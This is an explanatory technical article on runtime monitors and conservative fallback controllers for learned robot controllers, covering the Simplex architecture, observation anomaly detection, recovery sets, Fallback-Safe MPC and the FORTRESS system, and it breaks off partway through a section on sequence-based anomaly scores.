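# Detecting anomalous observations at runtime and switching constrained agents to conservative fallbacks

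## What a runtime monitor and a fallback controller do

A runtime monitor watches a machine while it works and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A fallback controller is a simpler controller that takes over after the alarm and acts cautiously, for example by slowing down, holding position or braking to a halt. Engineers pair the two when they want the performance of a controller whose behaviour they cannot fully check in advance. The pairing dates from the 1990s, when engineers worried about faulty software in factories and aircraft. They now also use it with learned controllers, because a neural network is hard to verify and can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data.

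The running example is a warehouse robot. It drives at 2 m/s, reads a depth camera (which measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows) 20 times a second, and can brake at 2 m/s². It must not enter a protective zone around any person. From full speed it needs one second and one metre to stop, since v²/2a = 4/4 = 1, and it covers 10 cm between camera frames. The robot's observation is what its sensors report, which may differ from the true state of the robot and its surroundings. Most of the difficulty comes from that difference.

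### Constrained agents

Developers often train robots by reinforcement learning. The robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, so as to collect more. Reward alone is a poor guide to safety. In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, unconstrained learners earned high returns while running up safety violations, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) recounts. A constrained agent therefore keeps a second tally. Every time step t yields a reward r(t) and a cost c(t), and training looks for the policy that solves this problem:

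maximise E[Σ r(t)] subject to E[Σ c(t)] ≤ d

Here E means the average over many runs and d is the limit on total cost. The whole set-up is a constrained Markov decision process. A common way to solve it subtracts λ × (average cost − d) from the reward, raising the multiplier λ when the average cost is above d and lowering it when the average cost is below d. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the agent can break the limit while λ is still settling, and that too large a λ makes the policy too cautious to be useful. Newer methods reduce the first problem. In work on humanoid and aerial robots, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound on the violation that holds with high probability throughout training, provided the starting policy is safe. The bound is the bias in the cost estimate plus a sampling error that shrinks as the agent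 collects more runs.

Even a policy that fully meets its cost limit in training can have rare bad runs, because the limit applies to the average cost. Suppose the cost is 1 for every camera frame in which the warehouse robot is inside somebody's zone, and the limit d is 0.1 per shift. A policy that stays clear for 99 shifts and then spends ten frames (half a second) inside a zone during the 100th still meets the limit, because its average cost is exactly 0.1.

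The larger gap is that the average covers only situations that training produced. Suppose two policies choose the same action for every observation the training environment can generate, but when a depth image is missing half its pixels, which never happens in training, one brakes and the other accelerates. Their average reward and average cost in training are identical, so an algorithm that measures only those two numbers cannot select the one that brakes. The network's response to the broken image is a by-product of how it extrapolates.

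*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) shows that optimal solutions to constrained problems are vulnerable to an attacker who alters the observations, even though many such policies keep to their limits very well in noise-free simulation. In the warehouse, for example, cutting closer to people saves time, so the best permitted policy tends to use its whole allowance and has no slack left when a reading is slightly off. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight algorithms on a diabetes simulator to isolate the gap between meeting the constraint in training and being safe on patients with different physiology. Glucose control is very different from robotics, but the gap arises in the same way. The paper also tested a runtime shield around the trained policy to reduce the gap.

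Constrained training can carry over to new observations. SafeVLA applies it to models that turn camera images and language instructions into robot actions. According to *Physical AI*, this lowered safety costs without losing task success, generalised to out-of-distribution perturbations and transferred to some real-world cases. But such experiments cover only the perturbations they test, and a robot at work will meet others. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that deployment needs runtime monitoring, anomaly detection and conservative fallbacks in addition to constrained training.

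### Faults, novelty and attacks

An observation is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the data used to develop the controller or the perception model that feeds it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes several causes. Hardware or software can fail, as when a camera blurs, a sensor mounting works loose and vibrates, or a program reads Fahrenheit as Celsius. The surroundings can change, with more rain or fog than the designers expected. The training data may also never have covered the situation, because collecting examples was too expensive or dangerous.

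It helps to divide the anomalies a monitor faces into sensor faults, natural novelty and deliberate perturbations. With a sensor fault, the reading is wrong, though the world may be perfectly ordinary. With natural novelty, the sensor correctly shows something the agent never learned to handle, such as a person lying on the floor under a tarpaulin. A second sensor helps a great deal with faults, since a healthy laser scanner's readings will conflict with a broken camera's. It helps less with the person under the tarpaulin, because both sensors may show the same shape and the agent may still misread it. Unlike faults or fog, someone who deliberately alters a reading can adapt to the detector by choosing one that has the intended effect on the robot but looks normal.

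Hodge and colleagues also separate the operational design domain, meaning the conditions for which the developers designed and assured the system, from the smaller region that the model has learned. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the design domain of a car built for Europe, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the model may not recognise the rare sign if it saw only a few training images of it. Safety claims hold only inside the design domain, so they cover the rare sign despite this gap in what the model has learned. A monitor that checks only for departures from the design domain, such as exceeding a weather limit or crossing a map boundary, will not flag the sign.

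### The Simplex architecture

The standard way to combine an untrusted controller with a trusted one is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. Their original goal, described in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), was to let factories change control software without shutting down, and did not involve learning. In one of the paper's anecdotes, a research department had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant, but the line manager refused to install it because the last attempt to modify the control code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

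The usual protection against computer failure was to run identical programs on several machines and take a majority vote, which made upgrades even harder. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote the new ones and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Sha and colleagues proposed instead to let redundant programs give different outputs, as long as each meets the same basic requirements. They compared this to an airliner's oxygen mask, which is far inferior to a pressurised cabin but keeps the passengers alive. They demonstrated the idea on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer must keep balanced upright, and invited audience members to insert arbitrary bugs into its control program while it ran. The changes could improve the balancing but not worsen it, because the system fell back on the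 old controller when a change was bad.

In 2001 Sha published a general version, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", and later explained the principle with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program that is proven correct and a fast one that is not. The programmer can run the fast one under a timer, check that its output is in order, which takes little work, and use the slow one if the check fails or the time runs out. The combination is correct whatever the fast program does.

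Unlike with sorting, there may be no way to tell whether a command to a physical machine, such as a steering command, is the right one. But engineers can often tell whether the simple controller could still recover from the state that the command leads to, and Sha's rule is to allow the command whenever it could. The Boeing 777 follows the same logic. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated and new, its secondary controller is based on the control laws of the Boeing 747, and the aircraft under the normal controller should stay within the envelope that the secondary controller can handle.

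Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a compact statement of the design. It has a primary controller, which pursues performance and carries no guarantee; a fallback controller, certified beforehand to keep the machine within a safe region; and a decision module, also certified beforehand, which watches the state and hands control to the fallback when the machine could leave that region within the next update period. (The literature has many names for these parts. "Advanced", "complex" or "performance" controller usually means the primary, and "baseline", "safety" or "backup" controller the fallback.)

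The safe region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing bad has happened yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It has not hit the wall, and it will. For the warehouse robot, let s be the distance to the edge of the nearest person's zone and v the speed towards it. If the person stands still, the robot can stop in time exactly when

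s ≥ v²/(2 × 2), or equivalently 4s ≥ v²

At 2 m/s this requires one metre. The decision module can now work frame by frame:

1. It takes the current s and v and the command that the primary controller proposes.
2. It calculates s and v one frame (0.05 s) later, assuming that the robot carries out the command.
3. If the new values satisfy 4s ≥ v², it lets the command through.
4. Otherwise it discards the command and applies full braking.

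If the primary controller holds the speed at 2 m/s, the monitor lets the robot continue at s = 1.1 m, because the robot will still have exactly 1.0 m left at the next frame. At 1.0 m the check fails, and the robot brakes and stops at the edge of the zone. A real design would add a buffer.

This procedure also shows why the primary controller needs no verification. If the current state satisfies the inequality, the next one does too, because either step 3 has confirmed this before the module accepts a command, or the fallback brakes, which preserves the inequality. By induction, a robot that starts in such a state never enters the zone. The argument doesn't depend on how the primary picks its commands, so the proof still holds if a developer swaps in a larger neural network. Hobbs and colleagues count it among the scheme's main attractions that verification gets no harder as the primary grows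 more complex and doesn't have to be repeated after an update. They add that the scheme is no substitute for having some confidence in the primary. If the primary constantly triggers the brakes, the robot stays safe but makes no deliveries.

Designers still have to verify the braking law, the check and the switch, along with the conditions they depend on. Sha requires that faults in the primary controller cannot corrupt the trusted parts, that the trusted parts always run on time, and that the fallback works despite every fault the designers have allowed for.

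### What the decision module takes for granted

The induction is about s and v. The decision module never has s and v. It has numbers that software computed from sensor readings.

Suppose the depth camera freezes and keeps sending its last image. One second later the robot is 0.9 m from a person's zone and still moving at 2 m/s, but the image shows 2.9 m. The module calculates that 2.8 m will remain at the next frame, checks that 4 × 2.8 is well above 4, and approves the command. The robot enters the zone 0.45 seconds later at full speed. The proof is still valid for the distance shown in the image, but the robot was 2 m closer than that.

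Sha and colleagues wrote in 1995 that they assumed the states of the plant were observable. In *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, Crenshaw explains that the decision module relies on a model of the world, which another component builds from sensor data. For a small car on a walled track, the software cannot detect a collision directly; it can only register that a distance sensor has returned zero. If the sensor has failed, the system may classify an unsafe state as safe. The audience could put any bug they liked into the control program of the early pendulum prototype, but the demonstration depended on an accurate reading of the rod's angle. Crenshaw notes that the prototype could not have prevented a fall caused by a faulty or corrupt sensor.

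Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how the machine responds to commands, so a fallback designed for the intact machine may no longer work. If the warehouse robot's brakes were worn, for example, the 2 in the inequality would be wrong.

Newer perception systems have not removed either problem. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a design in which large neural networks help build the model of the world, but they still put a Simplex architecture at the runtime layer. They warn that sensor noise, perception errors and distribution shift inevitably carry over into that model, and that other components should not treat it as unquestionable ground truth. They suggest that a perception component should report "unknown" or "degraded" when the conditions it relies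 on no longer hold, instead of a confident guess.

### State monitors and observation monitors

A robot therefore needs two kinds of monitor. A state monitor, like the one in the classic decision module, assumes the observations are correct and tests whether the robot is about to break its limit. An observation monitor tests whether the observations can still be trusted. It usually computes an anomaly score, a number that rises as an observation looks less like normal operation, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold. The table shows what each monitor does on the warehouse robot.

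| Situation | State monitor | Observation monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera works; primary controller steers towards a person | Alarm | Silent |
| Camera frozen on an empty aisle; person ahead | Silent | Alarm, if it compares successive frames |
| Camera works; fog from a cold store fills the aisle, nobody near | Either, depending on how the fog reads | Alarm |
| Attacker erases the person from an otherwise normal image | Silent | Possibly silent |

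Each image from the frozen camera is an ordinary picture of an aisle, so a detector that scores single frames against the training data will not flag it. An observation monitor has to detect observations that are wrong as well as those that are unlike the training data.

Hobbs and colleagues similarly separate a boundary monitor from a failure monitor, which looks for failed or stale sensor signals and keeps the safety system from acting on them. Their main example is a system that automatically pulls F-16 fighters out of dives towards the ground. A failure in a supporting subsystem blocks the automatic recovery, because a broken navigation unit might otherwise cause the aircraft to roll upside down and pull into the terrain. Blocking makes sense there because a pilot is flying. The warehouse robot has no pilot, so an observation alarm has to start the fallback, which must work without the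 suspect camera from wherever the robot is. The states from which it can do so indefinitely form the recovery set. Crenshaw built a small version of this for laboratory cars tracked by an overhead camera. The vision software reported its confidence in each car's position, and cars stopped when their positions were not well known.

### False alarms, missed alarms and delay

Both kinds of monitor can make two types of error. A false alarm, or Type I error, is an alarm raised when nothing is wrong that would have led to harm. A missed alarm, or Type II error, is a failure to raise an alarm when harm is coming. How much each error matters depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, where failing to detect a person in the doorway is serious, but reopening unnecessarily matters little because there are nearly always stairs.

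An observation monitor can raise a false alarm even when it is right that the data are unusual. Suppose the warehouse gets a glossy new floor. The depth images now look unlike anything in the training data, so the anomaly score jumps and the monitor raises an alarm. If the robot would have crossed the floor without trouble, this is a false alarm, because it stopped a robot that was going to do no harm. A detector can therefore score well on a test that checks only whether it can tell if an image came from the training distribution, and still stop the robot needlessly in the warehouse.

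The other way a monitor can fail is by raising a correct alarm too late. Detection delay is the time from the start of an anomaly to the alarm. At full speed, the robot travels 10 cm during each frame of delay, which leaves it less room to brake. If the camera freezes when the robot is 1.5 m from a person's zone, an alarm five frames later leaves exactly the 1 m it needs to brake. If the alarm comes six frames later, the robot ends up inside the zone.

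## Designing a fallback that does not need the failed sensor

After an alarm about its depth camera, the warehouse robot can still measure its speed v with its wheel encoders, which track how fast the wheels turn, but it can no longer measure the distance s to the nearest person's zone. It can still brake fully, because that doesn't require knowing where people are, but it can't steer around them. The designer of a fallback has to work out which measurements will still be trustworthy after the alarm, and what the robot can keep safe using only those.

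Research on monitors has often been vague about the fallback. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) found that complex vision-based systems mostly respond to an alarm by handing control to a human driver or braking hard, and that braking hard may be unsafe on a highway. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) built two fallbacks for an aircraft that taxis using a camera, but described fallback design as an open research area.

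### Common fallbacks and when they are unsafe

| Fallback | What it still needs | When it is unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop in place | Brakes | In a fast traffic lane, or with no room left to stop |
| Pull over and stop | A view of the lane and the shoulder | When the failed sensor was the one covering the shoulder |
| Land | Control of tilt and descent; clear ground below | Over a road, a crowd or a burning roof |
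| Keep moving without vision | Motion or touch sensors; open space | Near people, walls or drops |
| Hand over to a person | Somebody alert, with a view of the scene | When nobody responds, or the person depends on the broken camera |

For road vehicles, the stopped state at the end of a fallback is called the minimal risk condition. According to the entry *Minimal risk condition* in the vocabulary of BSI, the British standards body, the form it takes depends on the setting and the fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway might move to the hard shoulder and slow down gently, while a low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) might stop immediately.

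Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, but it needs more sensing. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes an automated car that hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The car may be unable to detect whether its path to the shoulder is clear, so stopping in the lane could be the best it can do. The essay calls this the attainable condition. The expected condition is what a working driving system could reach in the same vehicle on the same road, which here is the shoulder. If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the two are the same, since no driver could reach the shoulder either. After the deer strike they differ, and the essay counts the stop in the lane as a failure of the driving system, though possibly an excusable one. If systems were judged only by the attainable condition, one that could only ever stop in its lane would always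 pass. A designer can instead identify the expected condition first, then add the backup sensors the car would need to reach it.

Regulators have mostly not specified what kind of stop a vehicle should make. A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements set out when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but not how, or in what end state. Stopping in the lane is one of the guidance's examples. In April 2026 the engineering body SAE noted that the draft neither required companies to report a stop in an unsafe place nor defined one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Robotaxis in service have shown why the stopping place matters. ISO's *Intelligent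 transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and an in-lane stop, but leaves out the decision to start one because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the cases that call for it.

A fallback that hands control to a person needs a second fallback in case that person does not respond. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary of the UN regulation, explains that a system which relies on a human must check that the person is ready before transferring control, and must stop by itself if nobody responds. A remote operator may be unable to help if their only view of the scene comes from the failed camera.

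A robot can try several fallbacks in sequence. In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), a robot with no admissible action left first makes a safe stop. If that fails, it reverses to the last state in which it had an admissible action, then replans with more candidates and a shorter horizon, and finally calls a human operator. Reversing is safe only if the space behind the robot is still clear, so after a sensor failure it may be riskier than staying put. The paper also recommends that developers report how often the robot reaches each step.

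With enough redundancy, a robot may still be able to perceive its surroundings after a sensor fails. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes that an automated car run several different neural perception models with a voter between them, and keep a separate, deterministic perception path without AI to switch to. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems* (2024) uses one state estimator for each possible pattern of sensor failures, each ignoring the sensors that would be affected, and looks for a command that is safe under every estimate. The robot therefore doesn't have to identify the faulty sensor immediately. If the warehouse robot's camera shows 3 m of free space and its laser scanner shows 0.8 m, braking is safe whichever is right. Sometimes no command is safe under every estimate. To help decide which estimate to discard, the method uses further estimators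 that each exclude the sensors from two failure patterns. These approaches work only if the remaining sensors are good enough to reconstruct the state. Often they are not, and the robot has to reach a situation where it doesn't need the missing information.

### Recovery sets

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give a formal definition of such a situation. Let x be the true state of the robot, u its command and w a disturbance, such as a gust of wind, from a known bounded set W. The next state is f(x, u, w). After the alarm the controller no longer has an estimate of x, only a fallback measurement y = g(x), such as the speed. A recovery policy π maps this measurement to a command. A set R of permitted states is then a recovery set if

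f(x, π(g(x)), w) ∈ R for every x in R and every w in W

If the robot starts in the set, the policy keeps it there under any allowed disturbance, using only the trusted measurement. Every state in the set is permitted, so the robot stays safe indefinitely.

Suppose the warehouse robot's rule is that it must not move while inside anybody's zone. The parked robot is then in a recovery set whose policy is to hold the brakes, and a person who walks up to it breaks no rule. If people always stand still, the states with 4s ≥ v² from the Simplex example also form a recovery set, because full braking preserves that inequality and needs no camera. If people may walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 m/s, more room is necessary. Braking from speed v takes v/2 seconds, during which a person covers up to 0.75v metres, so a moving robot needs

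s ≥ v²/4 + 0.75v

At full speed, this is 2.5 m instead of 1 m. The size of a recovery set depends as much on the designer's assumptions about people as on the brakes.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the idea with a delivery drone that uses a camera to avoid obstacles. Once it has landed in a field with its motors off, it needs no obstacle detector, so the landed states form a recovery set, but the states it passes through on the way down are not part of it. If the camera fails above a busy road and the drone simply descends, it lands in traffic. So landing is a safe fallback only from places where the drone can reach suitable ground without its camera.

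A machine can be within its limits but already in a state where the fallback cannot keep it there, such as a car two feet from a wall and moving too fast to stop. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), a paper about learned control of mobile-phone networks, notes that an alarm raised in such a state is by definition too late. It also requires the fallback to have more control authority than the learned controller, because otherwise the fallback could not undo the controller's actions.

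Some machines cannot stop, so they cannot use a recovery set made of resting states. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) instead certifies a "recovery tube" around a moving reference trajectory. The primary controller does not have to follow the trajectory as long as it keeps the robot inside the tube, where a recovery controller can bring the robot back to the trajectory. However, the recovery controller takes the full state as its input, so it would not by itself handle a lost sensor.

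Checking whether a moving robot, such as the warehouse robot or the drone, is in its recovery set or can reach it usually requires the information that the failure removes. The warehouse robot cannot test the inequality above without s, so its controller has to ensure, while the camera still works, that the robot will be able to reach its recovery set if the camera fails.

### How Fallback-Safe MPC keeps a way out

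Sinha and colleagues build this into the normal controller with Fallback-Safe MPC, a version of model predictive control (MPC). MPC uses a model of the robot to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first command, and then plans again from the new state.

1. Before deployment, the designer sets an error bound, the largest difference between the true and estimated state that counts as normal. A loose bound makes the robot keep larger margins all the time, while a tight one makes it trigger the fallback more readily.
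2. At every step, the controller computes two plans. The nominal plan pursues the task using the perception system's estimates. The fallback plan may use only the fallback measurement.
3. The fallback plan must respect every limit along the way and end in the recovery set, for all allowed disturbances and all perception errors within the bound.
4. The two plans must begin with the same command. The robot carries it out.
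5. If the monitor raises no alarm at the next step, the controller computes two new plans. If it does, the robot follows the rest of the stored fallback plan into the recovery set and then applies the recovery policy from there on.

The scheme works because both plans share their first command. The robot has to act before it has the next image, so its action must suit both plans, whether that image is good or useless. Suppose the warehouse robot's distance estimate can be off by 0.1 m and people stand still. Holding 2 m/s for one more frame covers 0.1 m, and braking afterwards takes 1 m. The controller can therefore approve that command only if the estimated distance is at least 1.2 m. If the camera freezes in the next frame and the alarm comes at once, the robot still has at least the 1 m it needs to brake.

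The safety proof is an induction like the one for the Simplex architecture. If a valid fallback plan exists now and there is no alarm at the next step, the controller can form another valid plan by dropping the first command and adding one step of the recovery policy at the end. It can always use this plan, so it never runs out of valid plans before an alarm.

Two drone simulations show what goes wrong without such a fallback. In both, the drone can always measure its tilt and velocity but needs vision to determine its position. In the first, vision fails while the drone is landing. Fallback-Safe MPC always has a plan ready to abort the landing and climb into open space, where the recovery set starts at an altitude of 2 m. A standard robust controller, which assumed perception would keep working, crashed.

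In the second simulation, the drone has to cross a road while staying inside a box of airspace. It can't just hover blind when its vision fails, because wind can push it sideways at about 0.33 m/s and eventually out of the box. The recovery set therefore consists of landed states on either side of the road. At each step the controller solves the planning problem once for each side and picks the feasible solution with the lower objective value. The drone first slows down, keeping a landing on the near side possible, and continues only once it has a plan that reaches the far side. Sinha and colleagues also tested a controller that flew normally and looked for a landing plan only after the failure. It came down on the road because no safe plan remained by then, so the drone had to fly differently before the failure to keep one available.

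These simulations gave the controller a perfect monitor. For a real monitor, Sinha and colleagues calibrate the alarm on trial runs in which the true state is known. They use conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits the chance of a missed alarm.

### The taxiing test and its assumptions

The full system, with an imperfect monitor, taxied an aircraft down a runway at 5 m/s in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line. A neural network estimated its position and heading from camera images, while wheel encoders always gave the correct speed. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

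Sinha and colleagues trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, and set the error bound at 1.3 m sideways and 7 degrees of heading. The anomaly score came from an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild images and rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly. In about a third of the runs, a disturbance such as darkness, rain, snow or motion blur began after 13 to 19 seconds and built up over five seconds. In an earlier demonstration without a fallback, rain had sent all 20 simulated aircraft off the runway.

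They used 100 runs to calibrate the alarm and 900 to test it. They observed no violations with the permitted risk of failure set at 10%. The rate of missed alarms stayed within its theoretical limit at every setting they tried, and the false positive rate was near zero even with a permitted risk of 5%.

A false positive here is a run in which the aircraft stopped even though the perception error never exceeded the bound. This is narrower than the usual meaning of a false alarm, because an error can exceed the bound without sending the aircraft off the runway. Sinha and colleagues report that over 80% of the runs in which the fallback triggered would otherwise have ended in failure. So up to a fifth of the stops may have been unnecessary, despite the near-zero false positive rate. They attribute these extra stops to the imperfect anomaly score.

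The guarantee behind the test rests on several assumptions:

- The fallback measurement is exact at all times. A fault that corrupts the wheel encoders along with the camera is outside the theory.
- The designer knows how the robot moves and how large the disturbances can be.
- A valid fallback plan exists at the start, before any alarm.
- The alarm comes no later than the first step at which the perception error exceeds the bound. The planner makes no allowance for detection delay, so an alarm one step late is a missed alarm as far as the proof goes.
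- Conditions in use match those in the calibration runs. The guarantee weakens by the statistical distance between the two, which nobody can bound tightly without further assumptions.

The test met the last condition by design, since the calibration and test runs used the same seven kinds of visual problems. The result is good evidence for an operator who can run trials in the expected conditions, such as a few flights in Europe for an aircraft trained on American runways, but much weaker evidence about problems that never occurred in those trials.

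The method also cannot return to normal control after an alarm, so the aircraft stays parked even if the rain stops a minute later. The recovery set covers only the limits the designer wrote down. A stopped aircraft within 6 m of the centre line counts as safe by this definition even when another aircraft is about to land on the same runway.

### Choosing fallback goals with foundation models

A designer can mark safe landing fields on a map in advance, but cannot know which roof will be on fire or hosting a party on the day. The drone's state, its position and velocity, does not include this information either. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha et al., 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system designed to fill this gap with foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of text and images. These models can recognise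 that a burning roof is a bad place to land, but they take seconds to answer and do not account for how a drone moves. FORTRESS therefore queries them during normal operation and stores the answers, so that only fast calculations are needed in an emergency.

During normal flight it prepares two things. One is a list of goals. An engineer writes a general strategy, such as landing on empty flat roofs, and a vision-language model marks matching points in the camera image. Depth data turn these into positions in space. The other is a test for hazards. A language model lists ways in which things could go wrong in the surroundings, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature". An embedding model then converts each of these phrases, along with many descriptions of scenes known to be safe, into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. For each hazard φ, FORTRESS sets a threshold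 Δ(φ) such that nearly all the safe descriptions are at least that far from φ. It treats a new place as dangerous when

distance(description of the place, φ) < Δ(φ)

The thresholds need no examples of failures, which robots seldom have. The test can also flag combinations. When Ganai and colleagues walked ANYmal, a four-legged robot, through a room under construction, the test accepted a person and a ladder separately but flagged a person standing on a ladder as a risk of injury to a worker.

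When the runtime monitor raises an alarm, object detectors identify what is near each point, and the stored test marks places to avoid. A planner then searches for a path to one of the stored goals. If it finds no path, it tries other goals and then other strategies.

On the drone's small onboard computer, finding landing points took 5.8 seconds on average, and listing hazards took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds, depending on the model. The stored hazard test took 0.011 seconds and the planner took 1.28 seconds. A hovering drone can wait that long for a plan, but the warehouse robot would travel more than 2.5 m in that time at full speed, so it would have to brake before planning.

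Ganai and colleagues compared the hazard test with asking a language model directly whether a scene was safe. The table gives balanced accuracy, which averages the share of dangerous scenes flagged and the share of safe scenes passed. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Boats (synthetic) | Cars (synthetic) | ANYmal (real robot) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
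| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Asking o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Asking o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A version of FORTRESS scores highest in every column, but the best version differs between columns. A developer who chose Voyage AI based on the boat results would have scored 0.73 on the real robot, well below two of the language models. The averages also don't separate missed dangers from false alarms. On ANYmal, FORTRESS with Qwen2 missed 18% of the dangerous descriptions and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones, while o4-mini missed none and wrongly flagged 30%. When choosing a landing place, rejecting a good roof usually does less harm than accepting a burning one, so o4-mini's errors may be preferable. However, o4-mini is slow, taking 2.7 seconds per question.

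The planning tests were more favourable. In the driving simulator CARLA, which Ganai and colleagues adapted for a drone over a city, FORTRESS planned a safe roof landing in more than 90% of attempts. It failed only when something dangerous occupied every roof. One comparison method did not consider what objects were and planned paths close to fire engines and rooftop parties, while another kept 4 m away from every object and often found no path. In a demonstration with model buildings, one on fire and one set up as a building site, a real drone landed on a garden roof.

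FORTRESS includes a theorem that covers only its last stage. If the planner finds a path to a region where the robot can remain, the theorem guarantees that the robot will get there without entering any marked hazard zone. This requires that the robot never stray more than a known distance from its planned path, and that the planner widen every hazard zone by slightly more than that distance. Because the planner checks only the waypoints on the path, they must also be close enough together that the robot cannot clip a hazard between two safe ones. The theorem does not show that the marked zones include every real hazard or that the model has picked sensible goals; the evidence for those is the measured accuracies above. FORTRESS also assumes that a separate monitor raises the alarm.

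FORTRESS also needs working sensors after the alarm. Its object detectors use the camera, its collision check uses depth, and in the drone demonstration an external motion-capture system supplied the position. It therefore suits alarms caused by unfamiliar surroundings. If the camera has frozen, the stored goals may still be useful, but the hazard test would run on an old image. A robot could use both methods, with a blind plan like Fallback-Safe's for sensor faults and FORTRESS for unfamiliar surroundings, provided that the monitor can distinguish the two. Ganai and colleagues also note that engineers still write the strategies by hand, that the goals cannot move (which rules out merging into traffic), and that each hazard zone has a fixed radius whatever the wind or surface.

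In two later papers, a foundation model chooses the fallback. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) has the model choose an emergency landing spot while a conventional controller flies the drone. The spot has to be flat, with no people or obstacles nearby, and the paper warns that clutter, reflections and sensor noise can make the vision system misjudge a surface. Running the largest models would require a network connection, which might drop during the emergency. In *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a vision-language model on a ship is given an image with numbered manoeuvres drawn on it and must reply with one of the numbers. If the reply is not in a valid format, the ship holds its position. The model acts only after an alert from a separate monitor, and the paper does not claim that the alert will come in time.

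## Choosing a detector for sensor inputs

Anomaly scores differ mainly in what they compare the current observation with. Some compare it with the training data, others with the observations just before it, and others with the observation predicted from the robot's last action. The choice of score limits which faults an observation monitor can detect, whatever the threshold.

### Scores for a single observation

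Let x be the observation at one moment, written as a vector of numbers. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give formulas for the most common scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far x is from the average training observation μ:

z = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together, and λI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose the warehouse robot measures the distance to the nearest obstacle with its camera and a laser scanner. Each reading averages 4 m with a standard deviation of 2 m, and the correlation between them is 0.96. If both sensors read 6 m, the score is about 1. If the camera reads 6 m and the scanner reads 2 m, the score is 50, although neither reading is unusual by itself. The Mahalanobis distance is therefore useful for detecting disagreement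 between sensors that normally agree, as well as readings far from their usual values.

It works poorly when normal data form several clusters. A robot that spends half its time parked and half driving at 2 m/s has an average speed of 1 m/s. It hardly ever drives at that speed, yet 1 m/s gets the lowest score. A density estimate avoids this problem by placing a small bump K of width h on each of the n training observations xᵢ and adding them up:

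p̂(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h), z = −log(p̂(x) + ε)

The score is high wherever there are few training observations nearby. The tiny constant ε avoids taking the logarithm of zero. The score suits faults that move readings into a region the robot never visits. It works less well as the number of dimensions d grows, because even two normal images are far apart in a space with thousands of pixels, so developers usually have to compress images first.

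The autoencoder, which Sinha and colleagues used in their taxiing test, learns such a compression. If f is the part that compresses the image and g the part that rebuilds it, the score is the reconstruction error:

z = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

Using an autoencoder's reconstruction error suits visible damage to images, such as rain, blur or missing pixels. But a flexible autoencoder can also rebuild some unfamiliar images well. For example, a uniform grey image from a covered lens may be easier to rebuild than an image of a cluttered aisle.

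### Scores for sequences

None of these scores will detect the frozen camera if x is a single image. One remedy is to score a window of the last L observations. The detector computes a list of features φ from the window, such as the mean, spread and slope of each reading, and measures how far they are from the features of normal windows:

z = distance(φ(xₜ₋ₗ₊₁, …, xₜ), normal feature values)

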